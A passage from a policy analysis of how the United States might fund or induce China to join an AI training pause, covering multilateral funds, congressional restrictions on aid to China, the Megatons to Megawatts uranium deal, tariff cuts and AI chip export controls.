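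If this is right, governments should give a larger share of their aid through international bodies when the public dislikes aid more. Milner tested this by comparing that share with polls on whether people wanted more or less aid. Her data covered rich donor countries from 1960 to 2000, with 643 observations, each for one country in one year. Polls were available for only 222 of these, mostly in the European Union, and she nearly doubled that number by estimating opinion between surveys. After she allowed for wealth, trade, government spending and the party in power, the share going through international bodies rose as the public turned against aid.

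Some of her other results were unexpected. She thought left-wing governments would give more through international bodies, but right-wing governments gave more. Joining the European Union seemed to reduce the share given this way.

In a check that matters more for a pause, Milner tested whether giving through international bodies affected later public opinion and found no significant relationship. She ran the test to rule out reverse causation, and it helps with that, but it also leaves her without evidence that pooling aid makes voters like it more. Governments may use multilateral funds because they expect voters to approve, whether or not voters do.

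Milner's theory also fits a payment to China badly. It holds that voters trust international bodies because those bodies give according to need, while they suspect their own governments of using money for political ends. Paying the world's second-largest economy to stop training AI models would be a political use of money, and routing the payment through a fund would not make it need-based.

### What Americans say about pooled aid

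Americans are less keen on international bodies than Europeans are. *The choice for multilateralism* (Milner and Tingley, 2012) compares several American surveys, including a 2000 poll by the Program on International Policy Attitudes in which 59% preferred giving aid through international efforts and 41% preferred that the United States act alone. The pollsters told respondents that a joint effort made other countries more likely to do their fair share, and that acting alone gave the United States more control.

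Milner and Tingley then asked, without giving reasons for either choice, whether the United States should give economic aid directly to a country or through an organisation such as the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund. Only 34% chose an organisation in the autumn of 2008, 27% a year later, and 22% of those with an opinion in 2010. The surveys are years apart and name different organisations, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, a president asking for money for a pause fund should probably mention the other donors in the first sentence.

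In 2010, 44% of the people who preferred direct aid gave American control as their main reason. Conservatives cared about control most. In the 2009 survey, an otherwise typical person was about 42 percentage points less likely to prefer an international organisation if they were "very conservative" than if they were "very liberal".

In an experiment just before the 2008 election, the researchers also asked half the sample to suppose that John McCain had won and the other half to suppose that Barack Obama had, then asked whether the United States should change how it delivered aid. Among McCain's voters, 63% wanted more direct aid under a President McCain, but 38% did under a President Obama. Obama's voters changed their answers much less.

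Pooling payments in a multilateral fund might suit a Democratic president better than a Republican one. Trump's voters would probably trust him to handle China more than an international board would, so a fund could lose him support at home. Under a Democrat, some Republicans might prefer the board, but not many, since even under Obama only 20% of McCain's voters wanted to move aid towards international organisations.

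These surveys cover three years in one country, and none named a recipient. Someone who likes the World Bank because it helps poor countries might still object to a fund that pays China.

### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were damaging the ozone layer. China and India had not joined. Both expected hundreds of millions of homes to get refrigerators, and they did not want to give up cheap chemicals unless richer countries covered the extra cost of substitutes.

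President George H. W. Bush's administration at first refused to pay. In May 1990 its negotiators argued that the World Bank could find the money in its existing budget. John Sununu, Bush's chief of staff, feared that a new fund would set a precedent for climate change, which would cost much more to address. American chemical companies and British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher wanted an agreement, and Bush gave way in June. He got a sentence in the treaty stating that the fund set no precedent for other environmental problems.

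Governments created the fund in London later that month. It pays developing countries' "incremental costs", the additional expense of obeying the treaty, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023). Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. The United States would pay a quarter of the total, which was $40 million, or $60 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

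The extra $80 million was plainly a side payment, and the United States agreed to it a year after the Tiananmen Square massacre, while it was sanctioning China. But the sum was tiny, and most American politicians did not yet see China as a military and economic equal.

The fund later made deals with China that look a lot like a paid pause, because China accepted money to shut down production it could have continued and outsiders checked the results. In 1999 the fund agreed to give China $150 million to close its CFC factories over ten years, with a new instalment each year once auditors had confirmed the cuts. In 2013 it agreed to pay up to $385 million for China to stop making a second group of chemicals by 2030.

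The checks did not catch everything. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although every country claimed to have stopped making it. A study the next year traced about half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government raided illegal factories, and emissions fell again. The fund kept operating, and the United States kept contributing to it. An AI pause would leave less room for such failures, because a secret data centre could do its damage before anyone detected it.

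Congress has seldom taken much interest in the fund. In 2024 the fund's governing committee had seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists Cuba in the first group and the United States in the second, so Cuba was helping to decide how to spend American money that Congress would never have given it directly.

The low cost helps explain the lack of interest. Donors agreed to contribute $175.2 million a year for 2024 to 2026, of which the American share is about 22%, or roughly $39 million. Over three decades, the American part of China's receipts was roughly $300 million, or about $10 million a year. By comparison, a 22% share of a $10 billion payment would be $2.2 billion.

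### The Senate votes on the Kigali Amendment

China's place in the fund became an issue in September 2022, when the Senate considered the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The amendment reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but contribute to global warming. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had approved it in May without opposition, but some Republicans later objected to China's more generous terms, according to ABC 17 News' *Senate approves treaty to combat climate crisis*.

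Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, objected in the Congressional Record's *Amendment to Montreal Protocol ("Kigali Amendment")* (2022) to the protocol's treatment of China as a developing country. That status gave China ten more years than the United States to meet the new limits and let it draw on a $4.5 billion fund whose largest contributor was the United States. Lee said this used "American taxpayer dollars to subsidize Chinese companies".

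Lee and Senator Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, offered an amendment declaring that China was not a developing country. It also required the secretary of state to propose removing China from the protocol's list before the treaty members' meeting in 2023. The Senate adopted the amendment 96 to 0, then approved the treaty 69 to 27, five votes more than the 64 it needed (Congressional Record, 2022). All 27 opponents were Republicans, and 21 other Republicans voted yes.

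Lee and Sullivan's amendment passed unanimously, but both still voted against the treaty. The amendment probably helped other Republicans more, by letting them oppose China's status while still supporting the treaty. It only required the secretary to make a proposal, and the United States could keep paying if the proposal failed.

Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, agreed with Lee about China but pointed out that China would keep its status whether or not the United States joined. That was a good argument for staying in an existing fund, but it would be much weaker for a new pause fund, because without an American contribution there might be no fund for China to draw on.

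American manufacturers also wanted the treaty. They led the world in making substitutes for HFCs, and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, predicted 150,000 new jobs. Congress had already passed a law in 2020 to cut HFCs at home, so the treaty imposed few new costs. An AI pause, by contrast, would hurt the leading American AI companies.

After the Kigali Amendment passed, Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, still objected that the treaty would subsidise China's compliance "with U.S. taxpayer funds", in *AFP Statement on the Passage of the Kigali Amendment* (2022). Several senators then introduced a separate bill to end China's status as a developing country. The Competitive Enterprise Institute praised the bill as long overdue in *Senate Bill Challenges China's Status as a Developing Nation in New Treaty*, but it did not become law.

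The Biden administration made the required proposal at the October 2023 meeting in Nairobi. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), China's delegate called it an attempt to politicise the protocol and asked for it to be removed from the agenda. The chair left the item in brackets while the countries talked privately. China kept its status, and the countries approved the fund's largest budget yet, $965 million for three years.

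The fund has also survived Trump's return to office so far. American delegates attended the November 2025 meeting at which members ordered a study of how much money the fund would need from 2027 to 2029, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

### World Bank loans to China

The World Bank has drawn far more attention from Congress. China has borrowed more than $60 billion from it since 1981, at first on easy terms and since 1999 at close to market rates. Milner and Tingley report that the loans infuriated some members of Congress as early as the 1980s.

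The United States cannot stop these loans alone. It had about 17% of the Bank's votes when Milner wrote, enough to veto changes to the Bank's charter, but loans need only a simple majority. In December 2019 the Bank adopted a plan to lend China $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year over the American representative's objection. Trump complained online that China "has plenty of money", but the Bank went ahead with the plan.

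The House's spending bill for fiscal 2027 would bar the development banks from lending to China, but American law does not bind the World Bank. Congress can order the American director to vote against a loan and can withhold money from the Bank, though it cannot cancel a loan that the other members support.

American pressure on the World Bank works better when other rich countries agree. According to Milner and Tingley, the United States persuaded its main allies to oppose World Bank loans to Iran from 1993 until 2000, when the coalition broke up. The Bank can also give way to Congress without a vote. In 1979 some House members threatened to block its funding unless it stopped lending to Vietnam, and its president, Robert McNamara, promised in writing that it would make no new loans there in 1980.

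Loans would be a poor way to pay for a pause. If the Bank charged China one percentage point less than other lenders, a $1 billion loan would save China $10 million a year. To give China $10 billion this way over 15 years, the Bank would need to keep about $67 billion on loan throughout, roughly as much as it has lent China since 1981. Congress would probably react to the $67 billion and ignore the small discount.

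### The UN Population Fund and the Green Climate Fund

The UN Population Fund (UNFPA) supports family planning and maternal health. It began working in China around 1980, when the government was introducing its one-child policy and officials were forcing some women to have abortions. In 1985 Congress adopted the Kemp-Kasten amendment, which bars American money for any organisation the president decides is supporting forced abortion or sterilisation.

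Ronald Reagan used the amendment to stop American contributions to UNFPA, and Bill Clinton restored them in 1993. Since then, funding has mostly depended on the president's party. George W. Bush and Trump cut it off in both of their terms, and Obama and Biden resumed it.

Congress tried to compromise in the 1990s. In most years it let UNFPA have American money if the agency kept it in a separate account and spent none of it in China. Congress also reduced the contribution by whatever UNFPA spent in China.

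These precautions did not protect UNFPA's funding in 2002. A State Department team sent to China found no evidence that UNFPA had knowingly supported coercion and recommended releasing the money. The Bush administration withheld the full $34 million anyway, arguing that UNFPA's help let the Chinese government run its programme more effectively. UNFPA was spending only a few million dollars a year in China, but women in more than a hundred other countries also lost American support. The House's latest bill keeps the ban.

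UNFPA was vulnerable because its work in China touched on abortion, which already divided American voters. The ozone fund pays China far more, but few people feel strongly about refrigerants. An AI pause would at first be more divisive than refrigerants and less divisive than abortion, and its opponents would try to make it more divisive. They could point out that the fund would be paying a government that uses AI for surveillance in Xinjiang.

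A pooled fund can lose American support for reasons unrelated to China, as the Green Climate Fund did. The fund helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. Obama promised it $3 billion in 2014 but delivered only $1 billion, including $500 million three days before he left office. Trump stopped paying. Biden gave another $1 billion, but Trump then cancelled $4 billion in outstanding promises and, in January 2026, withdrew from the fund. The fund had lent China relatively little, including $100 million for green investment in Shandong province. Trump objected to climate spending itself, and he did not need a vote in Congress to leave.

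### How Congress follows the money

The OECD counts aid as multilateral only when contributions are mixed so thoroughly that they "lose their identity", according to a definition Milner quotes. A government lawyer could use that definition to argue that contributing to a pause fund does not break the yearly ban on aid to China, because nobody could trace an American dollar to Beijing.

Congress has never been satisfied with this argument. Milner and Tingley recount that in 1972 a House subcommittee complained to President Nixon that members could not tell when, where or how international bodies would spend American money. Since then, Congress has found several ways to control money after it enters a multilateral fund.

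Section 307 of the Foreign Assistance Act requires the United States to withhold its share of whatever an international organisation spends on programmes for listed countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The president may also apply it to communist countries, including China. The section covers voluntary contributions to international organisations, the kind the ozone fund receives.

Congress can also earmark its contribution for a named country or purpose. Donors in general have been earmarking more often, which gives them greater control, according to *Multi-bilateral aid for disease control* (2022). Congress can instead withhold money until an organisation changes its behaviour. The House bill for fiscal year 2027 would withhold 15% of American funding for the UN until the UN met a list of conditions, up from 10% the year before (FMEP's *FY27 NSRP Approps bill* (2026)).

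Suppose a pause fund had $20 billion, half of it for China, and the United States contributed $5 billion. The table applies each rule to that contribution.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Withheld, in billions | American money left, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% until the fund meets conditions | House bill on UN funding | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| The American share of spending in China | Section 307 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
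| One dollar for every dollar spent in China | Spending laws on UNFPA | 5 | 0 |
| Everything, if the fund supports a forbidden programme | Kemp-Kasten amendment | 5 | 0 |

Section 307 would be the easiest rule for the fund to accommodate. It would reduce the fund from $20 billion to $17.5 billion, and the board could still give China its $10 billion if other donors made up the difference or other recipients took less. Members of Congress could tell voters that no American money had gone to China. The dollar-for-dollar rule would eliminate the U.S. contribution, because the fund would be giving China twice what the United States paid in.

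The next Congress may be more willing to finance pooled funds. In the July debate recorded in the Congressional Record, Democrats Lois Frankel and Rosa DeLauro criticized the House bill for giving nothing to the UN's regular budget. DeLauro said American companies win about $2 billion a year in UN contracts, more than the United States pays in dues. Supporters of a pause fund could make the same argument if the fund bought its monitoring equipment from American companies. But Democrats who defend the UN have not offered to defend payments to Beijing, and all 48 Democrats and independents present for the 2022 vote on the Lee-Sullivan amendment supported it.

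### Designs that might survive Congress

A pause fund could keep each donor's money in a separate account. The American account would pay for inspectors, monitoring equipment and help for poorer countries, while other governments' accounts would pay China. Building section 307's rule into the fund from the start would give Congress less reason to add a harsher one.

Money is fungible within a fund, so a separate account would not stop a US contribution from indirectly helping China. If the United States pays for the inspectors, Japan can spend more on China. UNFPA had a separate account in 2002, and the United States withheld its contribution anyway. Separate accounts would probably reassure legislators who want to vote for the fund and need to defend that vote to their constituents, but they would not reassure those who don't want China to receive money from anyone.

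The United States could also leave the payment entirely to others. Congress would then have no contribution to block, and a third party can sometimes pay for things that American law does not allow the government to fund. In 2002 the United States and Russia removed enough highly enriched uranium for about two bombs from a research institute near Belgrade. Serbia wanted help with its nuclear waste in return, but American officials had no authority to pay for that, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation, contributed $5 million.

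Foundations are unlikely to provide $10 billion for China. Rich US allies could, and South Korea and Japan paid for most of the work on North Korea's reactors. But both countries were within range of North Korean missiles, and it is less clear why Japan should pay for a pause that also protects the United States. Allies might ask the United States for concessions in return, such as lower tariffs or more military support, and Congress could obstruct some of these.

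A third design would pay any state that meets a published test. The ozone fund began this way, with a rule for developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. No law had to name China, and a member of Congress could defend the rule without having to defend China's government. Paying India, Brazil and others under the same rule would also help, since China would then be one recipient among many.

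Choosing a test for which countries to pay, and how much, is difficult. If the fund paid for each AI chip that a country switched off, the largest payment would go to the United States, which has several times as much AI computing power as China. If it paid countries below a certain income, China would qualify now but might not in ten years, and the US Senate has voted 96 to 0 against treating China as a developing country. Basing payments on lost investment would bring back the problem of exaggerated losses.

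A general rule can also let in recipients whom Congress likes even less. At the ozone meeting in November 2025, the United States and Israel had reservations about classifying the State of Palestine as a developing-country member, which would have given it access to the fund. The Palestinian delegation agreed to postpone the question for a year. American law has long barred contributions to UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member, and in 2011 it forced the United States to stop paying UNESCO. That law could also block American contributions to a pause fund open to every qualifying state, even before the fund paid China.

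The most promising combination is probably a general rule with separate accounts and American money limited to inspections. It would need several years of contributions in advance. The World Bank and the ozone fund already ask for promises three years at a time, though Congress still has to appropriate each payment. Other governments would still have to provide most or all of the $10 billion, and none has offered.

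### Whether a fund hides the payment from voters

Congress controls public money partly so that voters can hold someone responsible for how the government spends it. If a member votes for a "pause fund" and the fund sends $10 billion to Beijing, voters may never learn that their representative helped to pay China. An administration could choose a fund for that reason. Milner assumes that some voters, or groups they trust, know when aid goes through an international body. If nobody knows, the arrangement cannot reassure anyone and only helps the government avoid an argument.

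Defenders can reply that delegation is normal. Congress does not vote on every bridge or research grant, and it can question the officials who decide. Multilateral funds like the ozone fund publish their budgets and decisions. Lee easily found out that China could draw on that fund and that the United States was its largest contributor. Senators then debated both facts in public and approved the treaty with more than two-thirds of the vote.

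That is a good defense of the ozone fund, since the Senate knew in 2022 that China was eligible. A pause fund would need the same consent, and its supporters could not claim it if they kept China's likely share out of the law and the debate. Hiding the share would also be foolish, because a reporter or a hostile committee would find a $10 billion grant within days.

A fairer law would say that China may receive money, cap the amount, and require the fund to tell Congress before each payment. It could leave the fund's board to decide whether China had complied. Some members who might have voted for a vaguer bill would vote no, but those who voted yes would find it harder to say later that nobody had told them China could be paid. Supporters could no longer rely on a budget line that doesn't mention China, and would have to win votes by arguing about cost-sharing, inspections and the danger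 of AI.

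## Purchases, tariffs and chip sales in place of payments

Congress must approve any American contribution to a payment, even one made through an international fund. A president can avoid that vote by offering a rival something other than public money, such as purchases by American companies, lower tariffs on its exports, or permission to buy American technology. One American company paid Russia about $8 billion for uranium from old warheads, more than Congress authorized for Nunn-Lugar in its first 13 years. Advanced AI chips are the most obvious thing to offer China, but a pause would have to limit them, and Congress is close to restricting their sale.

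### Buying uranium from Russian warheads

In February 1993, in a deal that became known as Megatons to Megawatts, Russia agreed to take 500 metric tons of weapons-grade uranium out of its old warheads and sell it to the United States over 20 years. That was enough uranium for about 20,000 warheads. Russia expected to receive about $12 billion, according to GAO's *U.S. Purchase of Russian Uranium* (2000).

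Russia first diluted the uranium until it was useless for bombs but suitable for power stations. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the US government owned until 1998, then bought the fuel from a Russian state company and resold it to American power companies. The first delivery reached the United States in June 1995, according to the Energy Department's timeline, *HEU Agreement*. USEC and the White House celebrated the last delivery in December 2013, as Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) reported. By then Russia had turned all 500 tons into more than 14,000 tons of reactor fuel.

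The $8 billion USEC paid comes to about $400,000 for each warhead's worth of uranium. That covered only the enrichment, the work of concentrating the uranium. Russia also sold natural uranium, and Russian officials have put its total income from the deal at around $17 billion.

Unsold natural uranium nearly ended the deal. Power companies usually supply natural uranium when they order fuel and pay someone else to enrich it. USEC's customers did the same when they took Russian fuel, which left USEC holding natural uranium that belonged to Russia. Russia needed to sell it, but American miners had already accused Russian exporters of selling uranium below a fair price, and a 1996 law limited how much of it Russia could sell in the United States each year. World prices were also low. By 1998 Russia had accumulated unsold uranium and was holding up fuel deliveries.

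Congress rescued the deal in October 1998 by providing up to $325 million to buy the unsold uranium from two years of deliveries. The same spending law set political conditions on $35 million to supply North Korea with oil. The money for Russia was about nine times as much, and its main condition was commercial. Russia had to settle how it would sell the uranium from later years. A group of Western companies signed a contract covering those sales in March 1999.

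Arguments about money continued. GAO found that five deliveries had been late by the end of 2000, partly because Russia was unhappy with its revenue. Russia also feared that a Swiss company it owed money to would seize the payments, so in June 2000 Clinton used his emergency sanctions powers to put them beyond the reach of American courts. In 2002 the two governments approved a price formula tied to the market, and the shipments continued even after Russia invaded Georgia in 2008.

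### Why Congress objected less to uranium than to aid

Power companies provided nearly all the money, and they needed fuel anyway. *Megatons to Megawatts*, from USEC's successor Centrus Energy, still describes the programme as having had "no cost to taxpayers", which is reasonable except that it ignores the $325 million. Supporters could also point to the electricity Americans used every day. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said the warheads had powered "one in 10 light bulbs in America", according to The Moscow Times (2013).

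The deal's American opponents mostly wanted protection from competition, and they had a reasonable argument. A report summarised in Nuclear Engineering International's *Russian uranium troubles US producers* concluded that Russian imports had reduced prices, production and jobs in the American industry. USEC was about to close its Ohio plant, leaving it with one ageing plant in Kentucky. Congress could partly satisfy these opponents with a quota, but that wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks paying Russia is wrong.

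The fungibility objection applied at least as strongly to the uranium money as to Nunn-Lugar. USEC paid in cash, and the Russian ministry that benefited was also building a nuclear reactor in Iran. Congress still imposed far fewer conditions on the uranium money than on the aid. Russia was weak and fairly friendly in the 1990s, which helps explain why Congress tolerated the purchase, but not why it treated the aid more harshly in the same years. The form of the payment seems to have mattered a great deal.

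It is hard to think of an equivalent purchase from China. Russia gave up uranium that had a market price, but China would be giving up future training runs, which a buyer could not resell. The closest substitute might be the chips that China stops using. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an Nvidia H100, $10 billion would buy about 320,000 of them, or more if they were second-hand. But Chinese companies could keep using those chips to run existing AI during a pause, so they might not want to sell. American companies would need fewer chips after stopping their own largest training runs, and they would worry that someone in China had tampered with the hardware.

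### Tariff cuts

Congress has given the president much of its power over tariffs. Since 2018, presidents have added tariffs on Chinese goods mainly under the Trade Act of 1974 and a 1962 national security law, and a president can lower those tariffs without a vote in Congress. He would need a new law to go below the ordinary rates that Congress has set. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs, which left the president with fewer tariffs to bargain with.

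Congress has tried to stop this kind of concession to China before. In the 1990s Chinese goods faced ordinary US tariff rates only because the president renewed a waiver every year. After the Tiananmen massacre, Congress passed a bill attaching conditions on human rights, trade and weapons sales to the next renewal, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed it in March 1992. The House voted 357 to 61 to override the veto, but the Senate vote of 60 to 38 was six short of two-thirds, and Chinese goods kept the ordinary rates.

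In May 1993 Clinton set conditions himself, making the following year's renewal depend on China's progress on human rights. China did not make enough progress, but he renewed the waiver after American companies lobbied hard to keep the trade.

That history is more encouraging for Beijing than for supporters of a pause. American importers would defend a tariff cut, whereas no one would defend a direct payment to China. But importers would also defend the cut if China were caught cheating, so threatening to restore the tariffs would be a weak penalty.

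Tariff cuts are also an inefficient way to transfer money. Economists who studied the 2018 and 2019 tariffs found that American importers paid nearly all of the cost, so importers would probably get most of the benefit of a cut too. Chinese exporters would gain mainly by selling more. Suppose that a cut of 20 percentage points raises sales by 40% and that exporters keep a tenth of the extra sales as profit. Then:

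gain to exporters = value of goods covered × 0.4 × 0.1

A $10 billion gain would require the tariff cut to cover $250 billion of goods a year, and the United States imported only a little over $300 billion of goods from China in 2025. A cut on the $30 billion of goods in the September tariff plan would give Chinese exporters about $1.2 billion. Beijing might value the extra factory jobs more than the profits, which would make the concession worth more to it than these amounts.

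The larger cut would cost the Treasury up to $50 billion a year in lost revenue, five times the $10 billion payment, and Congress would never vote on it. Most of that money would stay with American companies and shoppers, so the cost to the country would be much smaller.

A tariff cut would lower prices for voters, but manufacturers that compete with Chinese goods, and their unions, would notice it immediately and would have allies in Congress. In January 2025, members of both parties introduced a bill to end China's normal trade status and set a minimum tariff of 35% on its goods. It has not become law.

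### The state of AI chip sales in December 2026

A president has even more freedom over technology exports. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which products need a licence and which buyers get one. Congress does not vote on these licences, and the department normally keeps them confidential.

The table lists the main decisions on AI chips for China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) covers most of the American policy changes, and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025) covers the halt and restart of H20 sales.

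| Date | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Require licences for certain advanced chips | Biden administration |
| April 2025 | Halt sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the export limits | Trump administration |
| July 2025 | Allow H20 sales again | Trump administration |
| August 2025 | Give the US government 15% of revenue from permitted chips | Trump administration, Nvidia and AMD |
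| December 2025 | Allow the stronger H200 for approved customers, with 25% going to the US government | Trump |
| January 2026 | Review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case | Commerce Department |
| November 2026 | Stop shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation | Nvidia |

The 15% arrangement was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. When Trump raised the share to 25%, he called it a tariff, and in January 2026 the administration collected it as an import tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

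The public knew little about who was getting licences until November, when Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish the applications. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

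The US approved these chip sales between December 2025 and May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that they included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, and that all four companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties. This was a large technology concession to China, and there is no sign that Trump got any limit on AI development in return.

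US approval of chip sales to China does not guarantee that the chips will be delivered. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter, then told investors on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). It also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). China has sometimes been reluctant to buy, too. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, partly to support Chinese chipmakers.

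### The bills to restrict chip sales

Congress first tried to restrict these sales through the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate included it in its defence bill in October 2025, but Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators removed it that December.

Three tougher bills have replaced it:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as capable as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, leads it in the Senate. Mast sponsored the House version, which his committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.
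- The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would require companies to track advanced chips after export.
- The Match Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those from the Dutch company ASML.

Senator Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). When all three measures joined the package, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

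Democrats want the restrictions as much as Republicans do. Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump on chips while he was meeting Xi in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren supports all three bills. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and will probably chair it from January.

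The committee's current chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, first publicly supported the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That day he held a hearing on chip smuggling with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By 9 December all three were in the House's final text of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

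The bills are not law yet. Trump could veto the whole defence bill, but when he vetoed one in December 2020, both chambers overrode him. If he signs this one around the end of the year, he will not be able to offer Blackwell chips to China until mid-2028 unless Congress changes the law. News reports on the bill mention no exception for an AI agreement.

The president would still have some room to offer weaker chips. Congress would get 30 days to block other licences for advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Blocking a licence would probably require a law, which the president could veto, and 34 senators would be enough to uphold the veto and let the sale proceed.

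### Why chips are an awkward inducement

Chip sales to China would cost the Treasury nothing, and under the 25% rule it would make money from them. China would pay full price, so it would gain only the difference between what the chips are worth to it and what they cost. If an H200 were worth $10,000 more to a Chinese company than its price, permission to buy a million of them would be worth $10 billion.

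Those million chips could break the pause in less than an hour. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, the time they would need to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is:

10²⁴ ÷ (10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes

Nobody could get 40% efficiency from a million chips connected for one training run, but at 4% they would still finish in about seven hours. The 150,000 chips approved for Tencent could finish the same run in under five hours if they were all H200s running at 40%.

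Delivering chips would also give China more reason to leave the pause. The more chips China owns, the more it loses by not using them for training, so L in the earlier inequality rises with every shipment, and China could ask for a larger payment to stay. If China left, the United States could stop sending chips but could not take back those already delivered.

Supporters of chip sales can reasonably reply that China will build AI data centres during a pause anyway, because the MIRI draft would let people keep using existing AI. Inspectors could more easily count American chips with known serial numbers than chips from an undeclared Chinese factory. Nvidia has also long argued that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But China could buy American chips and keep making its own, so the sales would help inspectors only if China also let them into its chip factories.

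### Monitored chips, hosted models and benefits outside AI

One way round the problem is to sell chips only to data centres that inspectors can monitor. Part of this idea already has support in Congress, where the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or similar checks. Nvidia has also begun requiring some foreign cloud companies to install software that can track its chips for US government audits, according to Faisal.

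A chip's location does not show what it is computing, so a pause would need much more intrusive monitoring than location tracking. China may refuse even location tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in the H20, and Nvidia denied there were any. In Congress, supporters would have to ask members who had just voted to ban Blackwell sales to make an exception for China, probably before anyone had shown that the inspections worked.

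The United States could instead keep the chips and let Chinese companies use them over the internet, with the option of ending that access within minutes if China cheated. But Congress regards remote access as a loophole. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to bring it under export controls, and the AI Overwatch Act also covers Chinese companies that use chips in foreign data centres.

Access to finished models is safer than access to raw computing power because the customer can send questions but cannot start a training run. However, a company can still use a strong model's answers to train its own. China would also have reservations, because its hospitals and factories would depend on a service that Washington could switch off. The models would have to follow Chinese censorship rules, which an American company would be uncomfortable explaining if Congress asked.

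Benefits outside AI avoid most of these problems, and the president controls some valuable ones. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of American engine technology for China's C919 passenger jet, then allowed them again about a month later as part of a trade truce. Congress did not vote on either decision. China needs foreign engines to build the plane, so a long-term export licence could be very valuable to China, and few American voters would hear about it.

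Members who follow China closely would notice and ask whether the engines could help its air force. Their objection would be weaker than the one against chip sales, because licensing engines would not undermine the pause itself. A package of engine licences and modest tariff cuts would probably face less resistance than any offer involving AI, but it might not be worth $10 billion to Beijing.

### Concessions that the next president can cancel

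Trump stopped H20 sales and allowed them again within three months, without a new law. China would have to assume that he or a later president could just as easily withdraw anything offered in exchange for a pause. An engine licence is worth less if an aircraft maker cannot plan production around it, and an exporter will not build a factory because of a tariff cut that might last a year.

Delivered chips keep working after the export licence ends, so China would want large shipments early in the pause. Congress would want them later, for the same reason it would resist paying cash up front. Tariff cuts and access to hosted models are easier to withdraw, which makes them more acceptable to Congress but less valuable to China.

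A law would make a concession harder to withdraw. In 2000 Congress ended the yearly waiver and gave China permanent normal trade relations, by votes of 237 to 197 in the House and 83 to 15 in the Senate. Business groups supported the change partly because companies could then invest without worrying about next year's tariffs. That law is still in force, but since 2018 Trump has used other laws to put large tariffs on Chinese goods.

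## Parliaments outside the United States and politics inside the recipient

If Congress refused to pay any of the $10 billion, America's allies could try to raise it themselves. Passing a budget is easier for them, because a Japanese or German cabinet usually has a majority in parliament. But both countries have spent years ending their aid to China. China might also refuse the money or ask for more.

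### Japan's aid to China

Japan began lending to China in December 1979 and became its largest single donor. *Forty-Two Years of Japanese ODA to China Comes to an End* (ODA means official development assistance) counts about ¥3.32 trillion in cheap loans. China is making its repayments on time, and they run until 2047. Japan also gave ¥157.6 billion in grants and ¥185.8 billion in technical help, such as language teachers. The programme came to about $32 billion at 2022 exchange rates, but only the grants and technical help, about 9% of the total, were gifts. A $10 billion grant would be more than three times what Japan gave China outright in 42 years.

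The history between the two countries made the aid easier to defend. The Diplomat's *Japan's Changing ODA Diplomacy* (2022) links the aid to Premier Zhou Enlai's decision not to press Japan for war reparations. Japanese companies also wanted the ports and railways that the early loans paid for.

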